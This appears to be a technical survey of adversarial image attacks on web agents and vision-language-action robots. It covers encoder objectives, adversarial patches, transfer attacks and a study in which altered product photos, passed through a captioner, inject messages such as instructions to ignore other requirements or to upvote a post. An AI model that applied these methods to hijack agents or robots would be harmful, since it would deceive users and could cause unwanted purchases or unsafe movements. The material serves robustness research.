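# Adversarial Images Against Web Agents and Vision-Language-Action Robots

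## How web agents and robot policies turn images into actions

An adversarial image is one altered to make a machine-learning model misread it. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers, where the harm was a wrong label. Developers have since connected models that take images to systems that act, so a misread image can now lead to a mistaken purchase or movement of a robot arm. A web agent observes web pages, uses a model to choose actions and carries them out in a browser. For example, it may compare listings in an online shop and place an order for its user. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", to a robot's movements.

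Web agents and robot policies have much the same architecture. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model processes those vectors together with text, and a final component converts the output into a click or a motor command. An attack on the pixels can change the action only if its effect persists through all of these steps.

### Encoders that learned from captions

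Many of the encoders in use were trained on images paired with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet and jointly trained an image network and a text network on them to produce CLIP. Both networks output vectors of the same length, called embeddings, and training makes the embeddings of a matching image and text point in more similar directions.

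Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N images and their N captions allows N² pairings, of which N are right. CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every pairing (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). Write x for an image embedding and y for a text embedding, both scaled to length 1, and t for a learned scale factor. The loss for matching image i to its caption is then

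$$-\log \frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}$$

The loss falls when an image's true caption scores high and all the other captions in the batch score low. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image was compared with its true caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

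In a comparison of training methods, learning to pick out an image's correct caption was about four times as efficient as learning to predict the caption's words. The resulting model, CLIP, can classify images without further training. To label a photograph, it embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

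The training objective has no term for stability under small pixel changes, and Radford and colleagues varied their training images only by taking random square crops. Nothing in training therefore forces the model to give two almost identical images almost identical embeddings.

SigLIP, the other encoder that recurs in this literature, changes the loss and keeps the idea. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for image i and text j is

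$$\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right)$$

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and b is a learned offset. The offset is there because wrong pairs vastly outnumber right ones. It starts at a strongly negative value, so that the model begins training close to "no" for everything and does not spend its first steps correcting the imbalance. Since no denominator runs across the whole batch, the method takes less memory, and Zhai and colleagues found it clearly better than the CLIP loss at batches below about 16,000; the gap closed as batches grew.

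CLIP and SigLIP behave much alike in use. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), classifying with SigLIP usually means applying a softmax over the scores of all candidate classes, as with CLIP. The scale and offset are the same for every class, so the ranking depends only on cosine similarity.

### From image vectors to a language model

A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text, reuses the image half of such an encoder. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes the design that most recent open models have converged on. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square tiles and outputs one vector per tile. (The literature calls these tiles patches, but that word has another meaning in this subject.) A projector, usually a small network, maps each tile vector into the language model's word-vector space. The language model then processes a sequence that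 mixes text tokens (words or fragments of words) with the mapped tile vectors, and it learns from paired images and text to predict the next text token.

No stage of this chain lists the objects in the image in a form that ordinary software could check before the language model acts. The chain is also differentiable from end to end, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how changing each input pixel would affect the probability of a given output token. Most attacks in this field use that calculation.

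### One step of a web agent

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a web agent's step into four stages: building an observation, querying the model, extracting a command and executing it.

The observation usually consists of a screenshot and a list of candidate elements, the buttons, links and pictures the agent could act on next. Agents build this list in two main ways, by drawing it on the screenshot or by taking it from the page's code. For the first method, *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) adapted Set-of-Marks, in which a script draws a uniquely numbered box around every interactable element on the page. The second method typically uses the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that exists for screen readers and similar aids. Agents that use this method still depend on the screenshot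 when the text doesn't distinguish between elements, for instance when the user wants the shirt with the thin stripes and the tree holds two entries that read "men's shirt, blue".

Some agents also use a captioner, a separate model that turns the images on a page into text before the main model receives them. The main model then receives each page image twice, as pixels in the screenshot and as the captioner's text. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) examines such agents.

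The model then receives the user's task, the screenshot and the candidates, and returns free text containing a line or two of explanation and a recommended action such as "click [21]". The agent's ordinary code searches that text for a command in the expected format and discards the explanation. It finds the element numbered 21 on the current page and sends the click to the browser. After the page changes, the loop starts again.

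Koh and colleagues let their agents click or hover over an element, type text into it, press keys, scroll, open and switch tabs, go to an address, move back and forward, or stop with an answer. They had the agents identify elements by number rather than by screen coordinates because many models at the time had not been explicitly trained to point to such precise locations.

The numbering both helps and hinders an attacker. The browser acts on a single number, so a very small change in the model's answer is enough to redirect it. But the number has no fixed meaning. Shops reorder their listings and layouts shift, so element 21 may be a shirt on one loading of the page and an advertisement on the next. Pixels that reliably make the model write "21" may therefore cause a click on something useless to the attacker. Han and colleagues centre their work on this gap between the model's answer and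 the browser's action. The gap is a reason to check, for any reported result, at which of the four stages the experimenters counted success.

### One step of a robot policy

Robot researchers call the program that maps observations to movements a policy. OpenVLA, the model that Kim and colleagues released, serves as the standard example, partly because its weights, code and training data are public. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) records that numerous later works adopted it as their backbone. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write its computation in one line:

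$$y = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

The vision encoder and projector turn the camera image x into tokens. The language model processes these together with the tokens of the instruction c, and an action head turns the result into the movement y. Everything before the action head is the VLM described on the previous pages.

OpenVLA's encoder combines SigLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without text and supplies finer spatial detail. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that each part produces 256 vectors per image and that the model joins the two sets tile by tile before the projector. The language model is Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained the whole model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

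OpenVLA represents an action as seven numbers that describe a change in the pose of the robot's hand. By convention, three are for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Because a language model emits tokens, each number has to be encoded as a token. For each dimension, Kim and colleagues divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with tokens for these bins. To move the arm, OpenVLA emits seven of these tokens, and the control software converts each one back into a number.

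If the range for forward motion ran from −2 to +2 centimetres per step, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. An altered image that shifted the output by one bin would have no noticeable effect, but one that shifted it from the middle bin to the last would move the hand 2 centimetres forward. Training doesn't specifically protect against the larger error, because the standard next-token loss treats every wrong bin as equally wrong. The bins stop at the 99th percentile, so no image can make the model output a single step larger than those in its training range. Serious damage would have to come from the direction of movement or from many steps in a row.

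OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card. It uses a single camera image for each action and, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), no history of earlier frames. It therefore cannot detect that the scene has changed implausibly since the last frame.

How well an attack on a public encoder carries over to a robot depends partly on whether the robot's builders froze the encoder, that is, left its weights unchanged while training the rest of the model. Builders of VLMs often do this, but Kim and colleagues found that training the encoder too worked better for robots. They tested a slightly smaller version of OpenVLA on a Franka robot arm, with 33 trials per method. Adapting all the weights to new tasks gave a success rate of 69.7%, against 47.0% with the encoder frozen. The standard errors are around 7 percentage points, so the size of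 the gap is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. OpenVLA's encoder therefore started from the public SigLIP and DINOv2 weights but moved some distance from them during training.

A second family of robot policies outputs actions as continuous numbers instead of tokens. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds a network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, to PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters. It takes more input than OpenVLA: two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions.

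The action expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. During training, Black and colleagues take a real chunk A and a random chunk ε and blend them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. The network learns the velocity that leads from the first to the second, which is A − ε. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own integration rule.) In operation, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the learned velocity:

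$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\; v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

The observation o, images included, steers each of the ten steps, and the policy encodes it only once per chunk.

The natural attack on OpenVLA is to raise the probability of a chosen action token, which has no direct counterpart in π0. π0 also uses several cameras, so an object that fills one camera's view may be small or absent in another's, and its joint-angle input does not come from a camera. However, π0 executes part of each chunk before it takes in new images, either 16 actions over 0.8 seconds or 25 actions over 0.5 seconds, depending on the robot. A manipulated frame has an effect only if it is present when π0 takes in new images, but it then affects the robot's actions for at least the next half-second.

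Later policies build on both designs, and the distinction between them has become less clear. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* presents OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that keeps OpenVLA's backbone but replaces the token output with a small network that emits continuous actions. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), recent policies use either discrete tokens or continuous heads on top of a range of VLMs, most of them with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Much of the research on attacks still uses OpenVLA for testing, although it is now an old and rather large model.

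### Perturbations, patches and the attacker's aims

A perturbation, in this field, is a change δ to the pixel values of an image under a limit on its size. The usual limit is an L-infinity bound:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The bound limits how much any single pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. Typically nearly all of them change, each by a little. Wu and colleagues allow changes of up to 16/256, a sixteenth of the full range of brightness, which they describe as a common standard for changes that people do not notice. This convention does not guarantee that a change will go unnoticed, and a viewer who looks for one on a flat, pale background may well find it.

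An adversarial patch makes the opposite trade. It covers a limited area, and inside that area anything goes. Lu and colleagues write the patched frame as

$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot R(\delta;T)$$

Here M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and R is the patch after a transformation T moves, tilts or rotates it. A patch is visible to people, so any success depends on their taking it for a sticker or decoration.

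Attackers with access to a model's gradients usually compute perturbations by projected gradient descent. This method calculates which way each pixel should change to serve the attacker's objective, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, brings any that have left the permitted range back into it, and repeats. An image optimised for one exact view may fail as soon as the view changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the average result over many random positions, angles and scales. Han and colleagues point out that this suits physical objects better than web pages, because web pages vary mainly in which other items appear next to the attacker's image and in what order. An attack is universal if a single perturbation or patch is meant to work across many images and tasks.

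A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker does not. A black-box attacker can instead query the model and learn from its outputs, or prepare the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model that was not used to optimise it. Lu and colleagues, for example, optimise a patch on one surrogate policy and measure its effect on others.

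The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead when a system has several components. An agent may be black-box where it sends screenshots to a closed commercial model and white-box where it runs an open-weight captioner on the user's computer. The attacker's knowledge may also differ between preparing the image and using it. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the agent's code and model while preparing the image, but that afterwards the attacker has access only to the image and cannot predict what else will be on the page.

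A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong outcome, such as getting the agent to put a particular seller's product in the cart, while an untargeted attack aims at any failure. Most of the web studies test targeted attacks, and Lu and colleagues' robot study tests untargeted ones. Attack success rates (the share of trials that meet the attacker's criterion) are not comparable between the two kinds. An agent almost never buys one specific wrong item by accident, so the attack accounts for nearly all of a 30% targeted success rate. Robots often fail without being attacked. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA typically completed fewer than 90% of trials on the tasks they tested. Measuring the effect of an untargeted attack therefore requires subtracting the failure rate without the attack from the failure rate under it.

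### Which pixels the attacker controls

A threat model covers both the attacker's knowledge of the model and the attacker's access to pixels. Published experiments fall into three groups by pixel access, which are easy to confuse because papers use the term "adversarial images" for all three.

The attacker with the least access controls only one image on somebody else's page, such as a seller's product photo or a picture in a forum post. In Wu and colleagues' setup, this attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent, the site's design or anyone else's listing. The image takes up less than 5% of the pixels that the agent receives in their experiments, and the site sets its position and size. The attacker doesn't need to break into the site, because it lets users upload pictures.

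Other experiments let the attacker change every pixel of the digital frame, in alignment with the scene, just before the encoder receives it. Han and colleagues place WebInject, an earlier attack on web agents, in this group because it assumes control over the entire rendered page. The equivalent for a robot is control over the camera feed or the computer that processes it. This is conceivable, since some robots send their images elsewhere for processing; Black and colleagues ran the model for their mobile robot on a separate machine over Wi-Fi. But an attacker with that much access might also be able to alter the motor commands directly, and would then have little need for adversarial images. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how fragile the model is than of what an outsider could do to it.

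A third attacker puts an object in the scene, usually a printed patch on the table or the wall, and needs no access to any computer. The printed colours, the lighting, the lens and the angle all affect how the patch appears in the pixels that reach the encoder, and the arm may cover the patch as it moves. Researchers often test patches by pasting them into simulated or recorded frames, which leaves out much of this. A pasted patch resembles a physical attack but is tested under digital conditions, so it seems best to count it as physical only once somebody has printed and filmed it.

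### Where the experiments take place

Researchers usually test web agents on VisualWebArena (Koh et al.), a set of 910 tasks that all require the agent to understand images. The tasks take place on three self-hosted websites (classified advertisements, a shop and a forum modelled on Reddit). Programs score most action tasks by checking the site's state after the agent finishes.

The common simulator for robots is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 manipulation tasks with written instructions and was built to study how robots accumulate skills. Three of its four suites have ten tasks each and vary the spatial layout, the objects and the goal, respectively. The fourth has a hundred mixed tasks, and the ten longest are called LIBERO-Long.

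*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 50,365 demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded on physical robots in 24 environments. Researchers now also use its robot and settings to test policies. Kim and colleagues evaluated OpenVLA on 17 tasks in this setup with ten trials each, so a single trial changes a task's score by ten percentage points.

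## How a small perturbation shifts an image embedding

A perturbation within the usual limits changes each pixel only slightly, but it can move the embedding a long way. An image has a great many colour values, and an attacker who knows the encoder can choose the small changes so that their effects on the embedding add up instead of cancelling out.

### The arithmetic of many small changes

A linear score shows how much this matters. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 input values. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, use this image size together with a limit of 16/255. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) Suppose that the score is a weighted sum w · x, that the weight vector has length 1, and that all the weights are equally large,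 so that each is either 1/√n or −1/√n, about 0.0026 in size. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\sqrt{n} \approx 0.0627 \times 388 \approx 24.3$$

With random signs, most contributions cancel. The expected change is zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the length of w, or about 0.063. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned perturbation moves the score 388 times as far as one standard deviation of the random one. A model can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

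Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the score depended equally on only k of the values, the shift would be ε√k, and for a single value it would be 0.063, no better than noise. A patch over 5% of the image could in principle change every value beneath it by the full range. By the same rough calculation, this would move the score by 0.05√n, or about 19.4, so the larger changes nearly make up for the smaller area.

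Real encoders differ from this linear sum in several ways. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so a shift of 24.3 is impossible, but an aligned perturbation still has more effect than random noise. In a real network, the gradient takes the place of w. Its entries are unequal and change with the image, so attackers recompute it after every small step. Pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction, and resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which can erase part of a fine pattern. Every transfer attack depends on a perturbation aligned with one encoder also being aligned with another, which the linear sum does not establish.

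### Three objectives for the embedding

The attacker still has to choose which score to change. Most published attacks on encoders use one of three objectives or a mixture of them.

One is to move the image embedding towards a text. In the version that Wu and colleagues use when they have no access to the agent's own models, z is a text that describes what the attacker wants the model to see, and z⁻ is a "negative" text that describes what the attacker wants it to stop seeing. With E_x for the image encoder and E_y for the text encoder of a CLIP model, the attacker seeks

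$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(E_x(x+\delta),E_y(z)\big)-\cos\big(E_x(x+\delta),E_y(z^-)\big)$$

and adds up this quantity over several CLIP models. If all the embeddings have length 1, the expression equals the dot product of the image embedding with the difference E_y(z) − E_y(z⁻). Whatever the two texts have in common drops out. If the photograph shows an apple and the attacker wants the model to see an orange, the perturbation doesn't have to make the picture look more like fruit, only more like an orange than an apple. The result is also easy to interpret: once the expression is positive, CLIP ranks the attacker's text above the negative one.

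Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, use distances in place of cosines. They maximise

$$\|E(x+\delta)-E_{\text{neg}}\|_2-\|E(x+\delta)-E_{\text{target}}\|_2$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two versions are nearly equivalent. Jiang and colleagues average the gradient over random crops of the image so that the perturbation still works when models resize their inputs differently. They want to make an agent prefer an item, which doesn't require the agent to misidentify it, and it isn't obvious which target text would do this best. They tried many pairs of texts and found that generic praise for the item's category worked best as the target.

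A second objective replaces the text with another image. The attacker picks a target image, computes its embedding and minimises the distance to it. Jia and colleagues write the loss for the pooled embedding as

$$1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

A caption gives an attacker one vector to aim at. A target image is a richer goal because it also gives one for every tile of the encoder's grid. Jia and colleagues write that AttackVLM, an earlier attack, transferred better between models when it matched images to images rather than to texts.

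The attacker can also do without a target and push the embedding away from its clean value. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, do this for a universal perturbation, so they minimise an average over many images:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\big]$$

At δ = 0 the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero, so the optimisation has to start from slight noise. It doesn't specify where the embedding should end up. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations often look to people like buildings with bits of nonsense lettering, while CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese.

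### AdvCLIP: one patch, many tasks

An attack on an encoder is more serious if it works regardless of what users have built on top of the encoder. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for this. Zhou and colleagues assumed that users download CLIP, leave it unchanged and train only a small layer for their own task. The attacker has the same public encoder but knows neither the task nor the users' data. Zhou and colleagues tried to make a single patch that would spoil any image for any such task. The patch covered 3% of the image, in the bottom right-hand corner.

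A generator network produces the patch. One part of its training loss pushes the patched image's embedding away from those of the clean image and its caption. In tests this was not enough, because the embedding of an altered dog photograph could move far enough from dog images for a classifier to label it a cat, yet stay close enough to text about dogs for a search engine to retrieve the right caption.

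Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that scrambles which images are neighbours of which. They define the strength of the link from image j to image i as

$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\ne j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)}$$

where d is the cosine distance between two embeddings and ρ is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour. The loss then drives the links among the patched images as far as possible from the links among the clean images and their captions. Two further terms limit the size of the change and make the patched picture look more natural. With all the terms together, the attack worked far better than with the push on individual embeddings alone.

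The tests covered five CLIP encoders, with image-text retrieval on four datasets and image classification on eight. Zhou and colleagues report the drop in the model's score in percentage points, which they call attack success rate. For the ViT-B/16 encoder, a patch prepared on the NUS-WIDE dataset lowered retrieval scores by 59 to 72 points and classification accuracy by 60 to 96 points. The drops were smaller for ResNet101, at 20 to 48 points in retrieval and 12 to 62 in classification. A conventional adversarial patch had much less effect. On one retrieval task with ResNet50, it lowered the score by 30 points, compared with 67 for AdvCLIP.

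These results show that tasks which share a frozen encoder can share its weakness. Zhou and colleagues prepared their patches on the victim encoder itself, so the results don't show that a patch would work on a different encoder. They called the setting "quasi-black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the task, but Huang and colleagues count it as white-box.

Huang and colleagues also retested two AdvCLIP patches on nine encoders and eight classification datasets, this time using CLIP's own text-based classification with no trained layer. On average, the encoders lost only about 3% of their clean accuracy. Poor transfer cannot easily explain such a small loss, because the nine encoders included those on which the patches had been made. Zhou and colleagues report classification results for two ViT-B/16 patches, and the weaker one lowered ImageNet accuracy by 67 points. If one of the nine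 encoders lost that much and the other eight lost nothing, the average loss would still be above 7%, but Huang and colleagues measured 2.5%. The different classification method may explain part of the gap. Even so, the drops of 60 to 96 points cannot be assumed to be typical of what an AdvCLIP patch does to a system built on CLIP.

Huang and colleagues later made two main changes to the method. They dropped the neighbourhood term and found that simply moving the embedding away from the clean one worked about as well as more specialised losses. They also optimised the perturbation on many encoders, concentrating at each step on those it fooled least. With one surrogate encoder, the perturbation reduced the classification accuracy of nine unseen encoders by 48% on average. With a pool of 64, it reduced accuracy by 76%, under a limit of 12/255 per pixel and with no visible patch.

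### Pooled vectors and tile vectors

Most of the attacks described so far act on the image encoder's pooled vector, which a typical VLM never receives. An encoder such as CLIP produces this vector for the whole image, often from an extra "class token" that gathers information from all the tiles. It also produces the tile vectors, called patch tokens, that VLMs and robot policies use. Only the pooled vector is trained to match captions.

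An attack on the pooled vector can still succeed because the same network computes the pooled and tile vectors, and pixel changes that move the pooled vector usually disturb the tile vectors too. Huang and colleagues optimised only for CLIP embeddings, yet their strongest perturbation lowered four VLMs' caption scores on the MSCOCO dataset by between 29% and 64%. However, the objective does not control how much of the effect carries over.

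Attackers can aim at the tile vectors directly. If they have a target image, the simplest method is to match each tile of the altered image to a tile of the target, but neighbouring tiles hold much the same information and many tiles have no sensible counterpart. Jia and colleagues first group the tile vectors of each image into a few clusters. They then look for the pairing between the two images' clusters that has the smallest total mismatch, and include that mismatch in the loss. The pairing ignores position, so the altered image can take on the target's content without its layout. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) keeps the clusters but relaxes the requirement that every cluster be paired, since forced pairings can push the image in misleading directions.

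The gain from tile vectors seems real but modest. Jia and colleagues removed one component of their attack at a time and tested each version on 100 images against GPT-4o. The full attack succeeded on 81%, the version without the tile loss on 76% and the version without the pooled loss on 78%. Differences of a few images in a hundred are weak evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also suggests a modest gain. Matching class tokens alone gave the lowest success rate of the variants it tested, but that rate was still 86.75%. When the attack mainly matched tiles, adding a small weight on the class token also helped, apparently by keeping the image's overall meaning consistent.

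For untargeted attacks the case for tile vectors looks stronger. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, cite earlier work in which disturbing the tile vectors damaged a VLM far more than disturbing the class token. Their own attack uses the vectors that come out of the projector. Write v_i for the clean vector at position i and v′_i for the altered one, all scaled to length 1, and τ for a constant. For N tiles, the attacker minimises

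$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot v'_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_i\cdot v'_j/\tau}}\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\cdot v'_i$$

The logarithm is the CLIP loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes each clean tile harder to match with its own altered version. The fraction stays the same if all the similarities fall by the same amount, so the term weighted by λ directly lowers the similarity between each altered tile and its clean version.

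Both terms run over the whole grid, although the patch covers just 5% of the image. To lower the loss much, the patch has to corrupt tiles it doesn't touch. It can do so through self-attention, in which a transformer updates each tile's vector with information from all the others.

### From a shifted embedding to a chosen action

If a model receives pixels only through its encoder, an attack on the pixels must change the encoder's output, but not necessarily towards a particular concept. An attacker who has the weights of the whole model can maximise the probability of a chosen output text without choosing a target embedding, as Wu and colleagues do with an open captioner. Only attacks that work through the encoder alone need to move the embedding towards a concept.

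Encoder-only attacks are attractive because they need little computation. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open VLMs whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. For Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

The same experiment shows that shifting an embedding gives little control over the description. Zini and colleagues tried to make each VLM describe the first photograph in a pair as if it were the second, using 1,000 random pairs from ImageNet. In separate runs, they only pushed the embedding away from its clean value. A small language model judged whether the one-sentence descriptions matched. The limits ε are fractions of the full range of pixel values.

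| VLM | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The untargeted figures may be somewhat inflated, since Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge found a difference between descriptions of unaltered images. The gap between the columns is far too wide for that to explain it. Quadrupling the limit to 0.20, at which many changes would be easy to see, helped with Qwen but hardly helped with the other three. Zini and colleagues report the descriptions but not how close each embedding came to its target. The failures on Phi-3.5 could therefore mean that the embedding never got close to its target, or that it did and the rest of the model still produced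 a different description.

Several components after the encoder can weaken or redirect a shift, starting with the projector. If the projector multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix P, a change Δ becomes PΔ, and any part of Δ that P maps to zero disappears before it reaches the language model. Pang and colleagues attack the projector's output for a similar reason, since the language model takes those vectors as input.

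The damage from a given shift also depends on the language model behind the encoder and on what the user asks. Huang and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo-3B and LLaVA-7B, which use the same CLIP encoder, at the same resolution with the same perturbation. Caption scores on MSCOCO fell by 53% for OpenFlamingo and 30% for LLaVA. On OK-VQA, a question-answering dataset, the losses were almost equal, at 28% and 32%.

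Pang and colleagues note that a prompt can help a model recover from a patch, because even when the patch garbles the scene, an intact instruction still indicates which objects are likely to be present. They therefore tried another objective, which suppresses the visual evidence for the instruction's words in the middle layers of the language model. The pixel changes that served this objective were largely unrelated to those that disturbed the projector's output, so disrupting one stage doesn't guarantee disrupting the next. The patches also lost nearly all their effect on policies whose robot training had substantially changed the visual representation, or whose action head smoothed out the disturbance over repeated steps.

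On a web page, the content around the attacker's picture can also weaken its effect. In a simulated test by Wu and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 55% to 13% when the picture took up less of the screenshot and text beside it described the original image. A wrong description is also not enough to determine an action. An embedding close to that of "orange" contains no element number for a click and no direction for a robot's arm, so the model has to derive these from the task and the rest of the scene. When Wu and colleagues had a commercial model caption the images for its own agent, 38% of the captions contained the attacker's message, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 19% of the trials.

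## Hijacking a shopping agent through one product image

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to put the planter with the most plants in the cart. A seller whose planter holds a single plant wants the agent to choose it instead. The seller cannot change the rival listings or the agent, and customers might notice a false product description, but the seller can upload a slightly altered product photo. Wu and colleagues built their study of web agents around this situation, and later studies of such attacks often use it for comparison.

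The study has two versions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports separate results for different kinds of attack goal. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, pools results across goals and adds an analysis of how an attack spreads through an agent's components. The main success rates therefore differ, although both versions seem to describe largely the same attacks.

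### Two hundred adversarial tasks

The test set, VisualWebArena-Adv or VWA-Adv, contains 200 tasks on VisualWebArena's three sites. Each task has a user's request, one "trigger image" that the attacker may alter, an attacker's goal and a starting page. To make a task, Wu and colleagues took an existing VisualWebArena task and kept the user's request or rewrote it slightly. They chose the trigger image at random from those that the best available agent had encountered during the task. They then used a list of templates to write the attacker's goal, and wrote a program to check whether the agent carried it out. The user's and attacker's goals always have different success criteria.

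The attacker has two kinds of goals. In illusioning, the attacker wants the agent to act as if the page were in a different state, for example as if a black phone were white or a listing were the cheapest in its category. In goal misdirection, the attacker wants the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as upvoting a post or leaving a friendly comment while it looks for a product. The goals describe outcomes rather than particular clicks because element numbers change from page to page.

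The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16/256, and only in one image that makes up less than 5% of the pixels the agent receives. That image is usually one of many, since 70% of the pages in the evaluation hold more than ten images.

Two choices in the design favour the attacker. Each run starts on the page that contains the trigger image, so the agent always receives it. Wu and colleagues also kept only tasks that the best agent had already solved. That agent completed just 17% of VisualWebArena tasks overall, and on the rest an attack might have failed only because the agent could not do the task. Even on the selected tasks, it succeeded in only 82% of new runs, because commercial models vary from run to run even at their least random setting. The attack success rates therefore apply to a competent agent that already has the trigger image on its screen. An ordinary shopping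 trip is less likely to end in a hijack, but Wu and colleagues do not estimate how much less likely.

### The route through the captioner

The most successful pixel attack targets the captioner rather than the main model's own vision. Captions help because web pages are hard for a VLM to read, since one screenshot may hold twenty small pictures mixed with text and buttons. Developers typically generate captions with a small open-weight model because it is cheaper and faster. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA as the captioner, an open VLM whose gradients the attacker can compute.

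Write z for the caption that the attacker wants, z_k for its k-th token and π_cap for the captioner's output probabilities. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that makes the whole caption as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \log\pi_{\text{cap}}(z\mid x+\delta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_k\log\pi_{\text{cap}}(z_k\mid z_{<k},\,x+\delta)$$

Each term in the sum takes the earlier words of the caption as given, so the pixels only have to make each word likely to follow the words before it. The later words are probably easier to obtain than the first few, because language models tend to continue a text the way it began.

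The captioner's output need not resemble a caption. In several examples, the captioner reproduced word for word a long message telling the agent to ignore other requirements or to upvote a post before continuing. In another, it described a jet ski with a labelled price of $3,500 as the cheapest item on the page, at $500. The main model receives this text in the same context as the user's request.

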